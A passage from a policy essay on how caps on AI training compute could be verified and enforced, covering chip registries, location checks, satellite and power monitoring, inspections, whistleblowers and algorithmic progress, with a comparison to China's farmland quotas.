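The strictest plans would gather chips in monitored buildings. Inspectors would have access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras would record who touched them, and instruments outside the chips would measure their power use and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to the whole building.

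Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think existing technology can solve this task. That seems right, but a shutdown also stops lawful work, and few governments would agree to one every time an inspector was unsure. The more refined tools are useful mainly because they would let permitted work continue.

According to Ansari, software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. At that accuracy, a cloud provider with 10,000 jobs would still misclassify about 500 of them. The result also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on training that a customer had disguised as other work.

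Re-running declared work is a more direct check. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. An inspector later picks some of these saves at random, repeats the training from each one on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next save. A large mismatch suggests that the developer did not train the model as it declared.

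Suppose the record of a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. An inspector who re-runs 20 has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false interval, and one who re-runs 50 has about a 93% chance. The larger check requires 5% of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 5×10^24 FLOP, which would take 4,800 H100s about a month, so the inspectors would need a large cluster of their own.

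Developers would also be reluctant to hand over their weights and data. Ansari describes one proposal in which the developer and the inspectors would use a neutral cluster that both trust. He judges that the whole method still needs research, because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Re-running checks only the work a developer has declared, which is the main objection to it. To look for a secret run on the same chips, an inspector has to account for the rest of the chips' time. If the chips could have performed 10^25 FLOP in a month and the declared work used 0.7×10^25, the operator should be able to explain the other 0.3×10^25, some of which will be ordinary idle time.

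The H100's built-in counters could help with this accounting. They track the chip's operations, and a regulator could compare their readings with the figure a developer reports. But the manufacturer designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat. They would be more useful for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

Time-limited chip licences, such as the "offline licensing" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, would stop or slow a chip once it had used its budget of FLOP. To renew the budget, the chip produces a new random number, the regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching key built in at the factory. An old licence cannot be reused because the number is different each time. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, that would slow an unlicensed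 chip to 1% of its normal speed.

Parts of this technology are on sale. The H100 can prove that it is running approved firmware, and Intel has a product that lets customers unlock extra processor features. One design adds 10,000 separate locks to a chip, but by Ansari's figures these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

But working prototypes of on-chip controls for governance do not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A less secure firmware version might come sooner.

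The strongest objection to these licences is that whoever issues them could switch off another country's data centres, which many governments would find unacceptable. A licence could instead require signatures from several governments, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how this would operate.

### Keeping new chips under supervision

A handful of companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If these companies cooperated, a regulator could record each chip as it left the factory. If that failed, their governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this approach would still work for clusters much smaller than today's. A thief would need to steal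 fewer chips to build a small cluster, but a secret chip factory would still be larger than the cluster it supplied.

A chip registry would use this advantage. The manufacturer would give each chip an identity that is hard to copy and record it in the registry. Buyers and sellers would report every transfer, and owners would report where their chips are and when they scrap them. Auditors would visit a sample of owners. If a company had registered 5,000 chips and the auditors counted 4,600, it would have to account for the other 400.

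No government yet runs a complete registry of this kind, though Ansari thinks one is possible in the near term and notes that customs data can already reveal suspicious trade routes. Secure identification still needs research. The bigger difficulty is the millions of chips already sold, and the later a registry starts, the more untracked chips there will be to find. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, hidden stocks could no longer grow, and the chips in them would slowly fail or become obsolete.

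Location checks could show whether a chip is where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, because a nearby chip on a slow connection can take just as long. Checks from several servers narrow the area.

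Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. He considers the software version possible in the near term, partly because the H100 already has a protected area that could hold the secret key. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering.

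The two assessments are compatible. An owner can't make a distant chip's signal arrive early, but the check also depends on the right chip answering. It should therefore work well against a dishonest reseller and less well against a government with its own laboratories. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already offers some location tracking, and the Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, could require some form of checking for exports.

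However, a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. A chip in the right data centre in Virginia could still be training a model that the law forbids.

### Finding capacity that nobody declared

Under a proposed cluster registration scheme, owners would declare large clusters before anyone searched for them. An owner would convert its connected chips into H100-equivalents and report any cluster above the legal limit to the regulator, which would then inspect and monitor it. US Executive Order 14110 required reports on very large clusters, but it is no longer in force.

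The duty to register would help inspectors even though dishonest owners would ignore it. Failing to register would itself be an offence, so an inspector who found an undeclared cluster would not need to prove what the chips had been doing.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task, so it covers chips at scattered sites that train one model. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the owner of one small group of chips could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

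MIRI therefore added a second test. A cluster would also have to be registered if it had more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s, because memory limits the size of the model each site can train. MIRI calculates that a secret network would then need five times as many sites. MIRI writes in its post that the change would nearly double the evader's costs, but the research paper behind the post gives an increase of about 50% for a model at the EU threshold.

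These limits would affect more ordinary users as chips improve. By the paper's figures, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has more than twice the computing speed of an H100, so eight of them already exceed the limit. Someone with a single powerful server could soon fall under a rule that used to apply to well-equipped laboratories.

If an owner does not register, investigators have to look for the building. Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data centre, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The table combines the descriptions by Koopmanschap and Barten with the time each site would need to reach two of the training thresholds, assuming it uses 40% of its computing speed.

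| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 290 days | 8 years |

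A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the towers are a clue that satellites could pick up. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. This clue disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about a month, but it would need about 79 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would ban it. Satellites could therefore do much more to enforce a high cap than a low one, at least against single sites.

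The figure of 10 MW comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres in satellite images, and it recognised every site in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained.

Nothing in the sample lay between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. There were also only four misses, and a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

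Searching a whole country is also harder than judging a picture of one building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, at least seven for every real data centre of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Thermal images may help, because a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day.

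Electricity records offer a second clue, since data centres draw almost constant power day and night. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency miners also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. At 0.1 MW, a data centre resembles any of millions of American businesses. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. The records also depend on honest utilities and officials, and in Fuzhou the party secretary protected a Bitcoin miner.

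Suppliers may notice a data centre that satellites miss, because it needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining suppliers' records with images, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for combining imperfect methods, so that one can catch what another misses. Two independent methods that each miss half of hidden sites would together miss only a quarter. But a smaller site has less visible cooling, a lower electricity bill and fewer employees, so the methods tend to miss the same sites. Combining them therefore helps least with small sites, which the regulator most needs help finding.

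All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think investigators could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, so a single hidden data centre might exceed even the highest proposed caps.

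### How many chips have no known owner?

Investigators can also start with the chips and work out who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had been traced only to Chinese owners as a group, and most of the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

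The figures probably refer to H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies that the total is about 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a few firms could account for most of the hardware if they cooperated.

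Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces ownership through estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and news reports, not by following individual chips. Its data do not show who uses the chips, and they leave out those smuggled into China. A registry would have to be much more precise, because a 1% error in a stock of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

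Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose. A million H100-equivalents in one place would be about as powerful as Colossus 2, the most powerful site on Epoch AI's list. Most of the unaccounted-for chips are probably in ordinary server rooms whose owners haven't appeared in public records.

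Epoch AI also maps individual sites, using satellite images and building permits. By late November 2026 it covered 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They average about 157 MW each, so finding them is poor evidence that anyone could find a site near the 10 MW limit. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that obscure sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the computers inside.

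### Training across many sites

Distributed training uses hardware at several sites to train one model. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies regularly exchange what they have learned so that they stay alike. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods let the copies exchange information much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes projects with a central coordinator from "decentralised" ones, in which volunteers contribute hardware and nobody is in charge. Large companies already use several data centres to train one model, mainly because a single site cannot get enough electricity. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5.

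Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled groups of unregistered sites and found that together they could exceed the existing compute thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The largest published distributed training run used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, which is about half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training and a twentieth of the EU threshold.

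The finding is a forecast extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and Rahman is least certain about results above 10^26 FLOP. He also estimates that dividing the work wastes a lot of computing. At the largest scales, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained in the ordinary way with a fraction of the FLOP. For a regulator concerned about dangerous abilities, the gap is therefore smaller than the raw totals suggest, although methods for dividing the work are improving.

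Distributed training does not reduce the amount of computing a model needs, as Kryś and colleagues emphasise. This is why Rahman, who works at MIRI, recommends measures that deal with chips and people. The table gives his ratings, which are judgements and not the results of tests:

| Measure | Effect on non-state developers | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
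| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman says the most effective measures are chip tracking, whistleblowing, and compute and memory limits for unregistered hardware, along with ordinary intelligence and police work. Chip tracking is particularly effective because dividing a project wastes computing power, so the project needs more chips. Large purchases also leave financial records, which investigators could examine much as they look for bank deposits split up to avoid reporting requirements.

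He recommends against the last two measures in the table. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors would have to guess its purpose from volume and destination. The "high" rating for limiting internet speeds applies only if a government could impose the limits, and Rahman thinks it could not because they would have to affect ordinary households. Limits on the connections between chips also look unpromising. Ansari calls the versions built into chips speculative, and such limits become less useful every year as training methods need less communication.

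### Inspectors and informants

In a challenge inspection, the regulator or treaty body names a suspicious site and sends inspectors at short notice, before the owner can remove much. The inspectors look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans. They also count the chips and check their identities against the registry. If a project is divided, one site may contain evidence that leads to the others. Rahman suggests inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because some networks can keep training after losing a few sites.

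Inspections need no new technology. Rahman cites an agreement between the United States and Russia that allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear facilities. American export officers already visit some foreign buyers of chips. But short-notice inspections to enforce a limit on AI training have only been proposed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that governments may see them as a threat to privacy and sovereignty, especially if they distrust the country sending the inspectors.

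The number of possible sites is an equally serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. At 18 inspections a year, visiting 10,000 of them once would take more than 550 years. Even a much larger inspectorate would need good reasons for choosing a particular site.

Employees and contractors can provide those reasons. In a whistleblower programme, an insider reports a violation through a protected channel, investigators look for independent evidence, and the insider receives part of any penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays 10% to 30% of the penalty. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. He recommends extending the idea to unauthorised training runs. The EU's AI Office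 already has an anonymous inbox for reports of violations.

Rewards based on penalties may attract few informants if the penalties are low. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so an informant on the same terms would receive at most $300,000. That is probably too little to persuade a well-paid AI engineer to risk a career, so a programme that rewards reports of training violations would need larger fines or a fixed reward.

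Whistleblowing should work best against large divided projects, because each additional site needs people to install and maintain it. MIRI assumes tens of thousands of sites and argues that somebody would eventually talk. But in Rahman's model, a project can pass the lower thresholds with far fewer sites and therefore fewer potential witnesses. A government project would be even harder to expose, because a foreign reward programme cannot easily reach its employees or protect them at home.

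## Is compute easier or harder to cap than land?

Compute is easier to cap than land when new chips leave the factory, and harder at nearly every stage after that. A few companies make all the advanced chips, whereas thousands of local governments can release land for building. But chips in use take up little space, can serve customers in other countries, and produce models that nobody can reliably take back. A compute cap also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

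Proposals to limit compute often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), for example, cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Writers on compute do not seem to have compared it with farmland, so the judgements in the last column of this table are untested inferences from the two records.

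| | Farmland | AI compute | Easier to cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or movable | A field stays where it is | Owners can move chips, and developers can move a half-trained model | Land |
| Visible from above | Yes, even for small plots | Only large data centres, and not what they are doing | Land |
| Measured once or over time | Once, as an area | Continuously, as FLOP add up | Land |
| Usable from another country | No | Yes, over the internet | Land |
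| Reversible | Partly, at high cost | Inspectors can stop a run, but nobody can reliably recall a finished model | Compute during training, land afterwards |
| Number of suppliers | Thousands of local governments | A handful of chip and equipment makers | Compute |
| Who gains from breaking the rule | Mainly developers and local governments | Developers, host regions and often the national government | Land, probably |

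### A small building can hold a very large computation

A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers about 2,000 square metres, or 0.2 hectares. In China, a project needed State Council approval if it took more than 35 hectares of ordinary cultivated land:

35 ÷ 0.2 = 175

The data centre is therefore about 175 times smaller than a plot that a province could still approve by itself. Yet at 40% utilisation, its chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, which is the EU's threshold. The 436-hectare Tieben steel works site has enough area for 2,180 such buildings, which would hold almost 22 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the world total of 20.2 million cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, though it would be hard to supply one site with the 22 gigawatts needed.

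Area is therefore nearly useless as a measure of compute. Electricity and money are much better. The 10,000 chips draw about 10 MW. At the earlier figure of roughly $31,000 per chip, they would cost $310 million, a quarter of the budget for the whole Tieben works. A purchase of that size is hard to keep out of company accounts.

Renting leaves a smaller financial trace. Heim and Koessler's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* assumes that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that rate, the month would cost about $13 million. The cloud provider would know about the rental, but an investigator looking for a new building or a large chip order would find neither.

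A developer that expects an inspection can also save the partly trained model, copy it to another site and continue training there, whereas a builder who has dug foundations in one county can't move them to another.

### The count changes while the building stays the same

A land inspector has to measure a site only once, because a factory that occupies 30 hectares today will occupy 30 next year unless someone visibly extends it. A training run's total compute grows every second. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a run at the data centre above would be legal for the first 29 days and exceed the cap on the 30th, while the building looked the same from outside. An inspector therefore cannot rely on a single visit and needs a continuous, trustworthy record of what the chips have done.

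The total also leaves out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all the existing compute thresholds do the same. Land quotas have a similar gap, since they cover a factory's site but not what the factory makes. The gap matters more for compute because an AI model mostly does harm when somebody uses it, while a land quota exists to protect fields, which are lost as soon as the factory is built.

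Because compute accumulates slowly during a training run, the regulator at least has time to intervene. A half-built factory has already destroyed the field, but if inspectors stop a training run after ten days, it leaves only a weaker model, and the chips can be used for lawful work the same day.

That advantage disappears when the run ends. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and the developer may want to keep one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

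Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and losing track of chips as only "difficult". These are one researcher's judgements, but the order seems right, and it affects how quickly inspectors must act. With quarterly satellite images, China can catch many buildings before they are finished. In the same three months, 10,000 H100s could finish three training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

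### Foreign chips are a substitute, while foreign land was not

Foreign land was no help to the officials who broke the land quotas. A company that could not get a site in Jiangsu could have built its factory in another country, but the mayor who wanted the factory would have lost both it and its taxes. An AI developer under a strict national cap, however, can rent chips abroad and bring the trained model's weights home, which gives it nearly everything it wanted.

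The closest Chinese parallel to countries competing for data centres is cities competing for factories. A city that kept to its land quota could lose a factory to a neighbour that did not, but Beijing could, in principle, punish the neighbour. No authority has that power over countries. Barnett argues that restraint on AI must therefore be global, and that states will keep accepting it only if they can check that their rivals are complying.

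### Nearly all advanced chips pass through a few factories

The best argument that compute is easier to cap than land is that advanced chips come from so few companies that a regulator could count them at source if those companies cooperated. China's land ministry never had such a count. It relied on reports from cities, and more than 20 cities failed to send them. Chinese authorities recorded between 66,000 and 179,000 cases of illegal land use in each year covered by the official figures above, because anyone with an excavator and a tolerant local government could start building.

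This advantage will probably last for some years. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today, but that a secret factory would become feasible if much smaller or simpler chips were enough to break the rules.

Barnett would use the advantage by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent from large data centres instead. That is nearly the reverse of the Diffusion Rule, which exempted small orders from licensing. His approach is easier to enforce, since a regulator can watch 50 large sites better than 5,000 small ones. But it would give the largest cloud companies more control over who can do AI research.

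However, counting chips does little about the millions already sold, and it limits the world's total capacity without limiting the size of any one run. At 40% utilisation, the existing 20.2 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5×10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for 250 runs at 10^27, the highest cap that anyone has proposed. A regulator with a perfect register would know who is able to break the cap, but someone would still have to check what those owners are doing.

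The companies are also based in a few countries, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. China could regulate its own land without help from other countries, but most governments that wanted to count chips at the source would need help from one of these countries.

### Algorithmic progress loosens a fixed cap

A land quota directly limits what the government cares about, the loss of farmland, while a compute cap limits a proxy for what a model can do. The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. Land has no close equivalent. Architects may learn to fit more factory space onto each hectare, but the quota still protects the same area of farmland.

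Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and related it to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The team estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the methods stayed the same while the compute varied. If b rises and capability stays constant, the compute needed each year falls by a factor of:

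e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which appears in the exponent, so a small error in k changes the result a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. The team doubts the higher figure but doesn't know what is wrong with it. When they looked instead at the models with the best methods at each date, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

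Anson Ho, who led that study, published a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He put the factor at about 10 a year if training after the main run is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 and admits his own guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimate, 60× per year, comes from a post by MIRI's governance researchers, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls, using the model that reached that level with the least compute. This is the right measure for a cap, which has to stop followers as well as leaders. But the 60× figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. In the discussion of the post, its author mentions several levels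 that gave factors of only 16 to 26, and one reader thought even those might be slightly high.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.8×10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 1.2×10^23 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1×10^23 |
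| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60 times | Some levels 16 to 26 | 2.8×10^21 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 3 times a year, based on what customers pay to run openly published models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This figure concerns the cost of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about training, but it is a reason not to treat 10 or 60 as settled.

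Even the middle estimates would create serious problems for enforcement. At a factor of 10 a year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s for a month today would need 1,000 next year and 100 the year after. The site would shrink from a building with conspicuous cooling towers to a shipping container with ordinary cooling units. A satellite survey that worked well when the cap began could be nearly useless two years later, even if nobody had cheated. Heim and Koessler likewise call efficiency gains natural progress rather than circumvention. An aggregation rule would not help, because the project would not have been split into hidden parts.

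### Would progress continue under a cap?

These estimates come from years when developers were using more and more compute, and a cap would change that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains come from a couple of changes that help large runs far more than small ones. The switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use, accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Together, all the innovations the study tested made training about 8 times more efficient at about 10^15 FLOP, while the switch to Transformers alone made it 352 times more efficient at 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

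If this is right, a cap that kept runs small would also deny developers some of the progress that threatens the cap. But as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, which can help small runs too.

Developers would adapt as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may have favoured large runs because developers were planning them. Under a lasting limit, they might put the same effort into getting more from small runs, as university laboratories already do. Chongqing adapted to its tight land quota in a similar way, gaining new building rights by moving villagers into apartment blocks. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress at first, but nobody has good evidence on how long the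 slowdown would last.

### Which way should the number move?

Ansari quotes Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls fixed ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold regularly. They also give reasons to raise it, since society may learn to cope with a given ability and regulators can examine only a limited number of models. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training runs, for instance by setting it at a tenth of their compute.

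Tying a threshold to the largest training run works for a reporting rule meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, but it would not work for a cap, because a cap stops the largest lawful run from growing. The threshold would stay the same while smaller runs produced more capable models. To keep forbidding the same abilities, a regulator would have to cut the cap every year by a factor that published estimates put between 1.1 and 300.

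China's experience with land quotas suggests that tightening a compute cap would be politically difficult. Its national plan allowed 5.32 million hectares of new construction land from 2006 to 2020. Some places had used up their share by the early 2010s and asked for more, and in 2017 Beijing added 3.48 million hectares, an increase of 65%. A compute regulator would face similar requests to loosen the limit while efficiency gains required tightening it.

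Barnett's alternative is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting some AI research. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks governments probably need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. Such a restriction would be far more intrusive than anything a land quota requires, and researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part.

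### Does visibility lead to compliance?

The Chinese experience suggests that a violation everyone can see may still continue for years. The Qinling villas stood in the open until Beijing sent a senior team, and in the United States thermal images did not stop xAI from running its turbines. The same is probably true of AI when one government is enforcing its own rules. Compute may even be harder to cap than land, because an image can show that a factory has replaced a field, but an image of a data centre shows only that somebody could be training a model there.

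The comparison with land holds less well between rival states. The people who could see the villas either had no power to act or had reasons not to. Under a treaty, the United States and China would watch each other's data centres, and each would have a strong interest in objecting to violations, so a visible violation might be much more likely to prompt action. Barnett warns that leaders may still be unwilling to carry out threats against a violator, but he expects that governments worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be worried enough to act.

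### Could a national regulator do without local officials?

The history of land quotas also suggests that a central ministry cannot rely on local officials to enforce limits on projects they profit from. In computing, Fuzhou's party secretary disguised a Bitcoin miner's electricity use, and Mississippi's regulator accepted xAI's turbines as mobile.

But a compute regulator would depend less on local officials. China's land inspectorate had 360 posts, and the country recorded about 123,000 violations in 2007, or more than 340 for each post. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of no more than 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is fewer than four for each post in an inspectorate of that size. National inspectors could visit all of them in person. The estimate is probably an undercount, and each post would have far more sites to cover if those of 0.1 MW begin to matter,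 since there may be 30,000 of them.

Local officials also control less of what the regulator wants to measure. A Chinese city government could expropriate a field and lease it out itself. A local government can approve a data centre's building and power supply, but it cannot produce chips and does not certify how many FLOP a model used. If the regulator gets its figures from chipmakers, cloud providers and its own inspectors, a sympathetic local official can delay an inspection or obscure an electricity bill but probably cannot hide a large cluster for long.

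### When the national government wants the threshold exceeded

Both inferences assume that the central government wants its own limit to hold. For land, it usually did. Beijing wanted growth as well as farmland, and it relaxed enforcement during the 2009 stimulus, but it had little reason to want unapproved building when it could have approved more. With AI, the central government may want training runs above the limit more than anyone else does. The US Justice Department defended xAI's power plant partly because the military uses the company's model, and a government that believes a rival is pulling ahead could make a similar argument for a training run.

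Barnett describes several ways this could happen under an international limit. Governments might stockpile chips before the limit begins, refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, or reject verification altogether. Even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had no secret programme, because it would have to open its most sensitive sites to a rival.

Better supervision of localities would not prevent this, since the locality would be following orders. Breaching a compute cap this way also matters more than breaching a land quota, because the damage from excess building grows with the area built on. A province that exceeds its quota by 20% loses somewhat more farmland than planned but keeps the rest, whereas a single training run above a compute cap could produce the model the cap was meant to prevent.

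Outside inspectors are the main remedy, and hostile governments have accepted them before, under the START treaties. The disappearance of researchers may also be evidence of a secret project. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing their absence.
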